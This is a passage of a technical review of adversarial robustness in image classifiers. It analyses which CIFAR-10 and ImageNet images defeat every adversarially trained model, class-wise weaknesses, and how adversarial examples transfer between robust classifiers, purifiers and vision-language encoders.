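Both counts predate the best current models or leave them out. If a new count includes today's best model, the share of images that defeat every model can't exceed 100% minus that model's robust accuracy.

MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in Bunzel's list of 98 models, 75.28%. That would put the limit at 24.72%, but the attack adapted to MeanSparse raises it to 26.90%. The vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained gives a tighter limit. It withstands AutoAttack on 74.97% of images, so at most 2,503 images can defeat every model in a group that includes it. An attack designed for this transformer might raise that number.

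Few of those failures would be clean errors, meaning images misclassified without an attack. The transformer makes 424 clean errors and misclassifies another 2,079 images under AutoAttack. The models in any group that includes it can therefore share at most 424 clean errors, compared with up to 1,658 for Wang and colleagues' four models.

The 2026 limit of 2,503 happens to be close to the 2,471 images that defeated all 17 models in 2021, but this does not show that the same images still defeat every model. Adding the transformer to the 17 models and running the same attack would leave the count at 2,471 only if the transformer failed on every one of those images. If the new always-failed set were again 68% of the limit, it would contain about 17% of the test set, but that proportion may not hold, and the accuracies alone would even allow a count of zero.

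The 98 models in Bunzel's list have an average robust accuracy of 53.44%, so the average model fails on 46.56% of images. The transformer fails on only 25.03%. At least 46% of the average model's failures must therefore be on images that the transformer classifies correctly under AutoAttack. Adversarial training with a better network, more data and longer training can thus produce a model that correctly classifies nearly half of the images that defeat a typical published model.

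No one appears to have counted the images that defeat all of the strongest models from 2024 to 2026. A count for even two of them would be informative. The best WideResNet on RobustBench fails on 26.29% of images and the transformer on 25.03%. Both would fail on 6.6% of the test set if their failures were independent, and on 25.03% if their failures overlapped completely. A result near the upper figure would show that two very different architectures fail on mostly the same images. The training data could still be the cause, since both models relied heavily on synthetic images.

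### Other budgets, datasets and norms

Published counts also appear to be missing for other perturbation budgets and datasets. Wang and colleagues report their four ResNet-18 models' accuracies under AutoAttack in several of these settings, which is enough to calculate the smallest and largest possible always-failed shares. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

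| Dataset and budget | Smallest possible share | Share if independent | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0% | 0.9% | 27.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 0% | 1.9% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0% | 7.8% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 31.4% | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 0.1% | 31.7% | 74.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8/255 | 31.6% | 47.2% | 82.4% |

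On Tiny-ImageNet, the four models' accuracies under attack add up to only 68.45%. Even if no two models withstood the attack on the same image, the other 31.55% of images would defeat all four. A large share of shared failures on that dataset would therefore be weak evidence of a common cause. The same applies to CIFAR-10 at 32/255, where each model fails on almost every image, so their failures must overlap heavily. Overlap is most informative at small budgets, where models that failed independently would share almost no failures, but both published counts use 8/255.

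Wu and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.06% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, the customary budget, so at most 13.94% of images can defeat every model in a group that includes theirs. Their CIFAR-100 model reaches 44.07% under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, so the limit there is 55.93%.

On ImageNet at 4/255, the accuracy of the best model in RobustBench's documentation means that at most 40.3% of images can defeat every model. The billion-parameter model with 71.0% accuracy lowers this limit to 29.0%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports PGD-100 and AutoAttack accuracies for 17 RobustBench models, including convolutional networks and transformers, on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. One Swin-B transformer withstands AutoAttack on 38.8% of the images, and one ConvNeXt-S, a modern convolutional network, on 53.6%. The table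 gives only overall accuracies, but the image-by-image results behind it would show how many of the 1,000 images defeat all 17 models.

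## Which images fail everywhere

In the count by Schwinn and colleagues, most of the images that defeated all 17 models show birds, cats, deer or dogs, while most of those that defeated none show planes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of each class, so the make-up of the test set does not explain the imbalance.

### Weak and strong classes

The same classes are weak under other attacks and training methods. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) ran five attacks on four adversarially trained WideResNets. In all 20 combinations, cars were the most robust class and cats the least. The table gives the models' accuracy on each class under PGD. Hypersphere embedding is adversarial training with a rescaled last layer.

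| Class | PGD-AT | TRADES | MART | Hypersphere embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 71.6 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| Ship | 63.1 | 71.8 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| Truck | 66.8 | 65.6 | 69.5 | 73.2 |
| Horse | 59.5 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
| Plane | 63.8 | 67.8 | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| Frog | 57.4 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| Dog | 38.6 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 51.5 |
| Bird | 39.1 | 37.8 | 45.1 | 41.0 |
| Deer | 36.7 | 40.6 | 37.7 | 47.9 |
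| Cat | 25.3 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 34.5 |
| All | 52.1 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 60.7 |

Every method is less accurate on dogs, birds, deer and cats than it is overall, and more accurate on the other six classes. The low accuracy on deer is partly due to the type of perturbation. Croce and colleagues found that accuracy on deer drops sharply under ℓ∞ attacks but not ℓ2 attacks.

Class differences explain only a little of the overlap between models. If the four models in the table failed independently across the whole test set, all four would fail on 3.4% of images. If they failed independently within each class, this would rise to 6.3%, because failures would concentrate in the classes the models find hardest. The four models of Wang and colleagues have slightly higher failure rates, but all four fail on at least 32.3% of images. Most of that overlap must therefore come from differences between images of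 the same class. For example, every model fails on some cat images, while few or none fail on others.

The gaps between classes may narrow as models improve. Croce and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the ten class accuracies, divided by their average, falls steadily as robust accuracy rises. However, this ratio can fall even when the gaps stay the same, because the average rises. In the table, the class accuracies for PGD-AT and hypersphere embedding both have a standard deviation of 15.0 points, but the ratio is 0.29 for PGD-AT and 0.25 for hypersphere embedding.

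MART is an exception to the trend, with a noticeably higher ratio than other methods with similar robust accuracy (around 57%). The table does not show this because plain PGD is too weak. Under PGD, MART has the smallest gap between its best and worst class of the four methods, 42.6 points. Tian and colleagues also tried a stronger version of PGD that sharpens the model's probabilities before computing the gradient. It lowers MART's accuracy by 9.1 points on cats and 10.2 on deer but by only 0.9 on cars, so the gap grows to 50.8 points. Weak attacks tend to miss failures in the classes that already fail most, so the PGD-10 count by Wang and colleagues probably omits many cats and deer.

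### Confusion in pairs

Under attack, the models' errors were concentrated in a few pairs of classes: cat and dog, car and truck, plane and ship, deer and frog, and deer and bird. Schwinn and colleagues found this by averaging the models' confusion matrices, which count how often a model gives each answer for each true class. Within each pair, errors were about equally common in both directions. The first two pairs are similar kinds of thing. They suggest that images in the other pairs have similar backgrounds.

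Wang and colleagues report similar patterns of confusion for all four of their training methods. Their PGD-AT model classifies 82.92% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy falls to 51.81% under a PGD-10 attack that can produce any wrong class, but only to 73.02% under a targeted version that must produce one wrong class chosen at random. Most vulnerable images can therefore be pushed into only some of the wrong classes.

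Tian and colleagues found pairs of classes that models confuse about as often in each direction. They found them on six datasets, including ImageNet and a set of photographed house numbers, where models confuse 6 with 8. To test whether backgrounds can cause such confusions, they trained new models on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, giving some digits the same colour. Under attack, the adversarially trained model confused the digits that shared a colour. The colours had almost no effect on the accuracy of models trained in the ordinary way.

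Many of the failures on real cats, too, depend on the background. Tian and colleagues noticed that the cats most resistant to attack had plain white backgrounds, so they put white backgrounds behind all 1,000 test cats. The number that a TRADES model classified correctly under attack rose from 262 to 403, while the number it classified correctly without an attack rose only from 710 to 742.

These failures also depend on which other classes the model can choose. In another experiment, the attack made a model classify 200 cat images as dogs. Tian and colleagues then removed all dogs from the training data and retrained the model. Under attack, the retrained model classified 119 of the 200 images correctly but still misclassified the other 81.

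Changing how a model is trained can also move failures from one class of a pair to the other. Reducing the TRADES weight β from 6 to 0.5 for dogs alone raised robust accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 33.6% and lowered it on dogs from 43.0% to 34.1%. Published methods usually treat all classes alike, which may be one reason the same class of each pair consistently has lower robust accuracy.

### When every model gives the same wrong answer

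Schwinn and colleagues show images that every model classifies correctly when unaltered but assigns to the same wrong class under attack. They include cats classified as dogs, a ship in the air classified as a plane, and a golf cart and an ambulance, both labelled "car", classified as trucks. The mistakes on the ship, golf cart and ambulance are easy to understand, and the labels of those images are debatable.

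Something about the individual image must lead the models to the same answer, because a general tendency to mistake cats for dogs can't explain such agreement. Under the stronger attack by Tian and colleagues, the TRADES model misclassified 738 cats, 254 of them (34%) as dogs. If 17 models each chose "dog" independently with that probability, all of them would do so on fewer than one in ten million of the cats they all misclassified.

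Schwinn and colleagues give examples but no count, so how often this happens is unknown. The attack also affects which wrong answer a model gives. The loss they used to count the images that fail on every model pushes an image towards whichever wrong class already has the highest score. Their own loss, Jitter, adds random noise to the scores during the search, and against one model it produced a much wider range of wrong answers. Counting how often models agree on a wrong answer would therefore require more than one attack.

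### A difference before any attack

The always-failed and always-defended images also differ before any attack. For each unaltered image, Schwinn and colleagues computed gradients that show how changes to the pixels would affect the model's output for each class. They then averaged the cosine similarity between these gradients, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. For most models, this average differed considerably between the two groups.

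The difference was slight for two models, one by Ding and colleagues and one by Pang and colleagues. Both also appear much more robust under attacks that use the cross-entropy loss than under stronger attacks, so their gradients may not be a reliable way to find their weaknesses.

This finding suggests that a model's response to the original image already contains a sign of its vulnerability. But errors on the original images could produce part of the difference, because Schwinn and colleagues designed the gradient measure to detect untrustworthy predictions. Repeating the comparison on images that every model classifies correctly before the attack would settle this. Comparing images within a single class would also help, because the two groups contain very different mixes of classes.

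### Are these the images that are hard to learn?

Researchers usually measure an image's difficulty by how a model handles it during training. The images that every model fails on are test images, which the models never train on. Hard training images may be similar to these test images, but findings about one group don't necessarily apply to the other.

In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, if $\bar{L}(x)$ is the average loss on image $x$ under attack during training, and $\tilde{x}$ is an image drawn at random from the same set, the difficulty score is

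$$d(x) = P\big(\bar{L}(x) > \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(\bar{L}(x) = \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big).$$

A score of 0.9 means the image is harder than about 90% of the set. The easiest images look alike and show typical features of their class, while the hardest are varied and unusual.

The researchers then trained one ResNet-18 on the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images, one on the 10,000 hardest and one on 10,000 chosen at random. Each set had 1,000 images per class, so differences in class mix could not affect the comparison. As in the similar experiment above, adversarial training on the hardest images alone left robust test accuracy close to chance. Longer training and other optimisers did not help.

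They also estimated an upper bound on how sharply each model's output can change as its input changes. The bound was 39 times as high for the model trained on the hardest images as for the one trained on the easiest when the training budget was 8/255, and 12 times as high when it was 2/255. A model trained on the full dataset fitted the easy images first, and its robust error on test images began to rise later, as it fitted the hard ones.

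*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* measures difficulty by how often the model misclassifies an image during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. When the researchers gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, robust accuracy hardly changed, so the model had learned little from those images that helped it resist attacks on new ones.

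One result from the same work suggests a link between hard training images and test images that always fail. A model trained without the 5,000 hardest images had 0% robust accuracy on them, while a model trained without the 5,000 easiest still classified many of those correctly under attack. An image left out of training is effectively a test image, so test images like the hardest 5,000 should fail too.

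However, this result concerns one training method, and an always-failed image must defeat many models. The hardest 5,000 images are also only a tenth of the training set. If the test set has the same proportion, it contains about 1,000 such images, fewer than half of the 2,471 that defeated all 17 models. Many of the always-failed images would then have to be less difficult. To test this directly, researchers could hold out different parts of the training set in turn, identify the held-out images that defeat every method, and compare that list with the images' difficulty scores.

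Hard classes can still be useful for training. *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples* (Losch, Omran et al., 2024) trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 but attacked the images of only one class during training. They used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and tested with AutoAttack. Attacking only cats gave 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes, while attacking only cars gave 17.1%. Without any adversarial training, robust accuracy was close to zero. Attacking cats even protected trucks better than attacking cars did (53% robust accuracy versus 35%).

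These results are compatible with the harm from training on the hardest images, because Losch and colleagues kept all the remaining images in the training set, unaltered, and a class that is hard on average still contains many typical images. They ranked classes by how uncertain an ordinary classifier is about them. The advantage of hard classes also shrank on CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, where random classes worked about as well.

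Another approach keeps the hard images and trains on additional altered copies of them. *Fairness is essential for robustness* (Mou, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that this improved average robustness on CIFAR-10 by 2.13% and worst-class robustness by 4.50%. At least some failures in the weak classes are therefore avoidable.

### Predicting failures on an unseen model

If vulnerability depends mainly on the image, we should be able to predict which images will fail on a model without examining that model. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* tests this on classifiers trained without adversarial training. Its predictor uses three known networks of different designs. For each one, a small additional network estimates the probability that a small perturbation would succeed, based on the known network's internal representation of the image. The predictor averages the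 three estimates to predict which images will fail on an unseen WideResNet-28-10.

The predictor's task is to pick out the test images that are attackable on all four networks. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged images that are attackable with the share of attackable images that it flags, and a perfect score is 1. On CIFAR-10, the predictor scored 0.682 when a single-step attack determined which images were attackable and 0.777 when PGD did. On CIFAR-100, it scored 0.831 and 0.893.

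The predictor's F1 score of 0.777 shows that it had real information about the images. When most images are attackable, flagging all of them also gives a high F1 score, but that explains only part of the 0.777. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each method its best score, and a threshold that flagged every image was always available. Since the weakest method scored 0.636 on the same task, flagging everything would have scored at most 0.636.

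Simpler methods based on the networks' confidence work almost as well as the predictor. Flagging the images on which the networks are least confident scored 0.754 on the same task, and the predictor beat the best confidence-based method by at most 0.023 on each of the four tasks. Vulnerable images are therefore largely those that the networks already classify with low confidence.

The predictor's scores were close to zero for images attackable only on the WideResNet, but by the same reasoning about flagging everything, such images made up at most 0.6% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Nearly every image attackable on the unseen network was also attackable on at least one of the known ones.

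These results may not carry over to robust models. The weakest method's score implies that fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images counted as attackable on all four networks under PGD. AutoAttack at 8/255 fools an ordinary WideResNet on every image, so either this PGD attack was much weaker or its perturbation limit was effectively smaller. The predictor also relies on networks trained on the same dataset as the target, so its success could just as easily come from gaps in that shared data as from the images themselves.

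## How often an attack on one robust model fools another

The counts so far come from separate attacks on each model. A transfer experiment tests whether an altered image built to fool one model also fools another. Robust models share some of these images, but the measured fraction depends heavily on the perturbation budget and on whether the count includes images that a model misclassifies even when unaltered. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested robust ImageNet classifiers at the usual budget of 4/255, using only images that every model classified correctly. Attacks built on one classifier fooled another on 5.8% of images on average, about a fifth of the rate for direct attacks.

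### Measuring transfer

The attacker builds inputs on a surrogate $f$, whose parameters are known, and tries them on a target $g$, whose parameters are not. For each image $x$ with label $y$, a white-box attack such as PGD on the surrogate produces a perturbation $\delta_f(x)$ within the budget. The target then classifies the altered image, and the attacker makes no further adjustments. The transfer rate is the share of these inputs that the target misclassifies:

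$$T = P\big(g(x+\delta_f(x)) \neq y\big).$$

This raw rate includes errors the target would make without any perturbation. If a target misclassifies 20% of unaltered images and 30% of transferred inputs, the perturbations account for only about ten percentage points. This difference is approximate because a perturbation sometimes corrects a mistake. Keeping only images that all the models classify correctly avoids the problem, as it does for the overlap counts.

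A low transfer rate may just mean that the target is hard to fool by any method. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. If transferred inputs fool the target on 6% of images and a direct attack fools it on 30%, the ratio is 20%.

### Transfer between robust CIFAR-10 models

For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues generated adversarial examples on each model in their collection and tested them on all the others. They used the fast gradient sign method and ten-step PGD, limiting perturbations to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. They also included ordinary networks in the comparison.

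Each robust target had about the same accuracy whichever robust model was used to make the adversarial examples, and only slightly higher accuracy when an ordinary model was used. Adversarial examples also transferred easily between ordinary models. They transferred least well from robust models to ordinary ones, for every robust surrogate, both attacks and both norms.

These comparisons use the target's accuracy on the transferred inputs, without subtracting the errors it already makes on unaltered images. Most of the robust models misclassify between 8% and 20% of unaltered images, while the added ordinary networks misclassify 5% to 7%. Transfer to robust targets therefore looks stronger than it is, and the gap between robust and ordinary targets is probably smaller than it appears.

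Wang and colleagues ran a more detailed test on their four ResNet-18 models, using each in turn as the surrogate. They divided the surrogate's inputs into those that fooled it and those that did not, then tried both groups on the other three models. Conditional transfer is the transfer rate within each group. Inputs that fooled their surrogate mostly fooled the other models too, while the rest mostly failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that certain images are vulnerable regardless of the model.

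Errors on unperturbed images could produce much of this difference. The PGD-AT model misclassifies 17.08% of images without an attack and 48.19% under PGD-10. An image that a model already gets wrong almost always stays wrong under attack, so about 35% of the inputs counted as fooling this model needed no perturbation. The share is also about 35% for Consistency-AT, 42% for TRADES and 48% for MART. Other models are likely to misclassify many of the same images with or without a perturbation, and Wang and colleagues do not describe removing these images.

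### Fragile images can look like transfer

Even if clean errors were removed, the inputs that fool the surrogate would still come disproportionately from fragile images, which need only a small change to be misclassified. Robust models tend to fail on the same images, so many of those that are fragile for the surrogate are also fragile for the target.

Suppose someone repeated the test by Wang and colleagues but attacked each target directly instead of reusing the surrogate's perturbations. If 40% of images defeat all four models, a direct attack on the TRADES model would succeed on at least 83% of the images that fooled the PGD-AT model, but on at most 15% of the others. This gap would appear even though the models shared no perturbations.

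A linear approximation shows how an image's fragility and the direction of the perturbation combine. Let $m$ be the target's margin on an image, meaning the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the highest wrong one. Let $w$ be the gradient of that margin with respect to the pixels. The best direct attack moves each pixel by the full ε against the gradient, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. The surrogate's perturbation lowers it by a fraction $a$ of that amount, where

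$$a = -\frac{w\cdot\delta_f}{\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}, \qquad -1 \le a \le 1.$$

The transferred input fools the target if $a\,\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 > m$, so it works like a direct attack with a budget of $a\varepsilon$. If $a$ is 0.25, a perturbation of 8/255 built on the surrogate has the same effect as a direct attack at 2/255.

A fragile image has a small margin, so even a poorly aligned perturbation can fool the target. Conditional transfer can therefore be high on fragile images even when the surrogate and target are vulnerable to perturbations in quite different directions.

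A better test would start with images that both models classify correctly and that direct attacks break on both. Every one of these images has some perturbation that fools the target, and the test would show how often the surrogate's perturbation is one of them. The experimenter could then try two substitutes on the same images:

- random noise that moves every pixel value up or down by the full ε;
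- perturbations that the surrogate produced for other images.

If the target failed on 60% of images with the surrogate's own perturbations, 10% with the swapped ones and 2% with noise, most of the transfer would depend on the particular perturbation. If all three rates were near 60%, the transfer would mostly reflect how fragile the images are.

No published study of robust classifiers appears to have used all of these controls. Wang, Zheng and colleagues came closest. They removed clean errors and compared transfer with direct attacks, but they compared overall rates rather than results for each image.

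### ImageNet classifiers at 4/255

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested four adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench: the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. They used 500 images from an ImageNet-compatible set made for a 2017 competition. The table shows the percentage of images on which ten-step PGD succeeded, with direct attacks in bold.

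| Inputs built on | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | **32.2** | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | **14.2** | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | **42.0** | 5.4 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | **32.4** |

Transferred inputs succeeded 10% to 32% as often as direct attacks on the same target, depending on the pair. Transfer worked best from Swin-B to ViT-B and much less well in the reverse direction. Small differences between cells mean little because the test used only 500 images. The lowest rate, 1.4%, represents seven images.

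The table also gives an upper limit on conditional transfer. Inputs built on Swin-B fooled that model on 32.4% of images and ViT-B on 13.6%. Even if every input that fooled ViT-B also fooled Swin-B, only 42% of the inputs that fooled Swin-B would have fooled ViT-B. Across the twelve pairs, this upper limit ranges from 4% to 52% and averages 23%. An input that fooled one of these models therefore usually failed on another, which is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Their models all had the same architecture and training images, and their test used a larger budget and probably counted images that were misclassified even without an attack. Any of these differences could have raised their rates.

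Common adversarial inputs must be rarer still, because they have to fool all four models. An input built on ConvNeXt-B has to fool Swin-B as well, so at most 5.0% of the images yielded a common adversarial input from that surrogate. The limits for the other three surrogates are 1.4%, 1.6% and 2.2%, so together the four sets of attacks could have found common adversarial inputs for at most 10.2% of the images. By comparison, up to 14.2% of the images could be always-failed under the direct attacks. A search against all four models at once might find common inputs that these attacks missed.

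Little of the transfer in this experiment comes from images so fragile that any perturbation of the same size would fool the model. Inputs built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images (two out of 500), while inputs built on the other three robust models fooled it on 6.8% to 7.4% of the same images with the same budget. The direction of the perturbation must therefore matter. This comparison only partly replaces the random-noise control, because perturbations built on an ordinary model have a structure of their own.

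An input can fool another model without fooling the surrogate it was built on. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested OPS, an attack that varies the input during its search to find perturbations that transfer well. Inputs that OPS built on ConvNeXt-B fooled that model on 4.4% of images, but fooled ResNet-50 on 8.8% and ViT-B on 9.6%. At least half of the successes against each of those two targets therefore came from inputs that had failed on ConvNeXt-B.

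Between ordinary models, OPS attacks transferred 14.3% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% for PGD attacks. Between robust models, the average rates were almost equal, at 5.9% for OPS and 5.8% for PGD. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks transfer between robust models because of similarities between the models, and that this doesn't require a specialised attack.

A larger test gave similar results. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran a range of attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, using a robust and an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 as surrogates. One of the attacks, GHOST, varies the surrogate's internal connections during the search. It succeeded against a robust Swin-L transformer on 0.53% of images with the ordinary surrogate and on 8.16% with the robust one. AutoAttack, aimed directly at the Swin-L, succeeded on 25.98%, more than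 three times the better transfer rate.

Switching to robust surrogates raised the success rate by an average of 6.42 percentage points across all attacks and robust targets. Some of that gain came from attacks that don't rely on transfer alone. BASES, for example, queries the target and uses the responses to adjust how much weight it gives each of its surrogates. Its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55% with robust surrogates.

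### What changes at 16/255

Much of the research on transfer uses a budget of 16/255. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues repeated their experiment at that budget, the average transfer rate between the four robust models rose from 5.8% to 37.2%, or from 18% to 43% of the success rate of direct attacks. They consider the larger budget misleading because such a strong distortion can damage the content of an image and so make many models less accurate, even if they share no particular weakness.

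Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, also tested transfer at this budget. They trained 36 architectures adversarially on ImageNet and obtained an ordinary version of each. Their transfer experiment used four small networks as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in both versions, and 2,000 validation images, two from each class. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients, averages gradients over copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness.

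The table gives the average accuracy over the 32 pairs of each kind. The last two columns compare this average with the targets' accuracy on the unaltered images.

| Surrogate | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on transferred inputs | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 | 80% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25% |
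| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58% |

Robust surrogates were far more effective against robust targets than ordinary surrogates were. Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.16% and argue that adversarial training makes models especially good at attacking one another. But attacks from robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of robust and ordinary targets by almost the same number of points. The robust targets ended up with lower accuracy mainly because they started lower, as each misclassified between 32% and 43% of the unaltered images.

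Awad and colleagues trained their robust models at a budget of 2/255 but tested transfer at 16/255, eight times as much. Direct PGD attacks reduced the eight robust targets' average accuracy to 36.4% at 2/255, 16.0% at 4/255 and 10.1% at 5/255. At 16/255, a direct attack would presumably fool these models on nearly every image. The transfer test therefore mostly covers perturbations larger than the models were trained to resist, and it can't show how often they would share failures at 2/255.

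The direct attacks can be used to estimate how much of a perturbation's strength survives transfer. Perturbations from a robust surrogate reduce accuracy to 13.16%, as a direct attack would at about 4.5/255, which is a little over a quarter of their nominal budget. Perturbations from an ordinary surrogate have the effect of a direct attack at about 1.2/255, less than a tenth of the budget. These estimates are rough because the direct and transferred attacks used different algorithms and different numbers of images.

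Attacks also transferred better between robust models with the same type of architecture. Robust convolutional targets averaged 9.0% accuracy against attacks from robust convolutional surrogates and 23.8% against attacks from the robust transformer surrogate. The one robust transformer target, ViT-B/16, averaged 19.3% against convolutional surrogates and 6.9% against the smaller transformer. When the architecture types differed, robust surrogates still lowered every robust target's accuracy much more than ordinary surrogates did.

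Some inputs fooled all eight robust models. On inputs built on the robust EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, the targets' accuracies ranged from 5.00% to 16.80% and added up to 67.5%. At least one target was therefore correct on at most 67.5% of these inputs, and at least 32.5% fooled all eight. The actual share is probably much higher. But all eight models could misclassify up to 31.85% of the same images without any attack, so clean errors could account for nearly all of that 32.5%. Counting only images that every target classifies correctly before the attack would show how many are real common adversarial inputs.

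Findings differ on how well attacks built on robust models transfer to ordinary ones. Croce and colleagues found this the weakest kind of transfer on CIFAR-10. In the ImageNet test by Djilani and colleagues, attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 35.19 percentage points more often when built on ordinary models than when built on robust ones. Awad and colleagues found the opposite. So did Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who allowed perturbations of up to 16/255. Their inputs built on a robust Swin-B fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time, while those built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary architectures 6.2% of the time.

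The budget probably explains much of this disagreement, since the studies that favour robust surrogates used 16/255 and the others used 4/255 or 8/255. The choice of models matters too, since Djilani and colleagues used an ordinary surrogate from the same family as the ordinary target, whereas the 6.2% comes from three targets with quite different designs.

### An ensemble of binary classifiers

In an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10, transfer was weaker than the researchers expected. For *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020), Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues built ROBIN, an ensemble of ten adversarially trained networks. Each network separates one class, such as cats, from everything else, and ROBIN picks the class whose network gives the highest score.

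Qian and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the usual ten classes as the surrogate for attacking ROBIN, which also consisted of ResNet-18 networks. At 8/255, ROBIN classified 63.49% of the transferred inputs correctly, compared with 44.84% under their strongest direct attack. They also steered each image towards the class that ROBIN ranked second, which should have been the easiest mistake to cause, but ROBIN's accuracy was even higher, at 72.61%. They concluded that a shared task and shared training data do not guarantee high transfer.

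ROBIN's clean accuracy was 80.53%. The transferred inputs lowered it by 17.0 points and the direct attack lowered it by 35.7, so transfer was about 48% as effective as a direct attack. That is well above the 10% to 32% that Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured between conventional robust classifiers on ImageNet at 4/255. ROBIN's design may not have made it unusually resistant. Testing this would require trying the same inputs on a second ten-class model, which Qian and colleagues did not report doing.

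The direct attack probably also overstates ROBIN's robustness. Qian and colleagues used PGD with 10 or 20 steps and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is also gradient-based. AutoAttack was introduced the same year, and ROBIN is not among the more than 60 CIFAR-10 models in the RobustBench table that Croce and colleagues published in 2021. If a stronger direct attack lowered ROBIN's accuracy below 44.84%, transfer would look weaker by comparison, but the transferred inputs would still have lowered ROBIN's accuracy by 17 points.

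### Systems that share components

Transfer can be much stronger when two defended systems share parts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation from an image before it reaches a classifier. Some blur or compress the image, while others rebuild it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. All passed their output to the same ordinary ResNet-50.

With perturbations limited to 4/255, attacks built using one diffusion-based purifier as the surrogate fooled systems with eight other purifiers on 58.0% to 96.2% of images. These rates include errors the attack did not cause, since the purifiers made the classifier mislabel 2% to 13% of unaltered images.

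Some attacks failed to transfer even though the surrogate and target used the same classifier. Inputs crafted against a surrogate with a simple blurring filter defeated DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, on only 7.4% of images. The attacker needed a surrogate that removed perturbations about as thoroughly as the target did.

The same study also measured transfer between vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It used LLaVA-1.5-7B and changed only the image encoder, the network that turns the picture into a form the language model can use. One encoder was the ordinary version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The other three, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, were adversarially trained versions of CLIP. The table shows how often attacks at 4/255 led to a wrong answer, counting only questions that every system had answered correctly before the attack. Direct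 attacks are again in bold.

| Inputs built on | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | **35.0** | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | **13.8** | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | **13.8** | 6.2 |
| SimCLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | **12.8** |

Adversarial inputs built on ordinary CLIP almost never worked against the robust encoders. Between robust encoders, transferred inputs were 43% to 91% as effective as direct attacks, a much higher rate than between the ImageNet classifiers. The robust encoders have the same architecture and started from the same model, and the systems share a language model. Transfer was strongest between FARE and SimCLIP, which both adapt CLIP without labels. TeCoA, which trains with text labels, shared only about half as many successful attacks with either of them as they shared with each other.

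With a budget of 16/255, inputs built on other robust encoders misled the FARE and SimCLIP systems about as often as direct attacks did. For example, inputs built on TeCoA misled the SimCLIP system on 34.8% of questions, compared with 33.2% for a direct attack. Transfer to the TeCoA system was weaker. Inputs built on FARE misled it on 25.0% of questions and inputs built on SimCLIP on 23.8%, compared with 35.8% for a direct attack. Inputs built on ordinary CLIP still misled the robust systems on less than 1% of questions, even though the budget was four times as large.

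## Why different training methods fail on the same images

Robust models could fail on the same images because the labels are faulty, because the models lack the data or size to learn the right answers, or because they all rely on the same image features. Wang and colleagues favour another cause, the training objective that their four methods share. Different images may fail for different reasons, so it matters how many of these shared failures each explanation can account for.

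### Wrong, ambiguous or outdated labels

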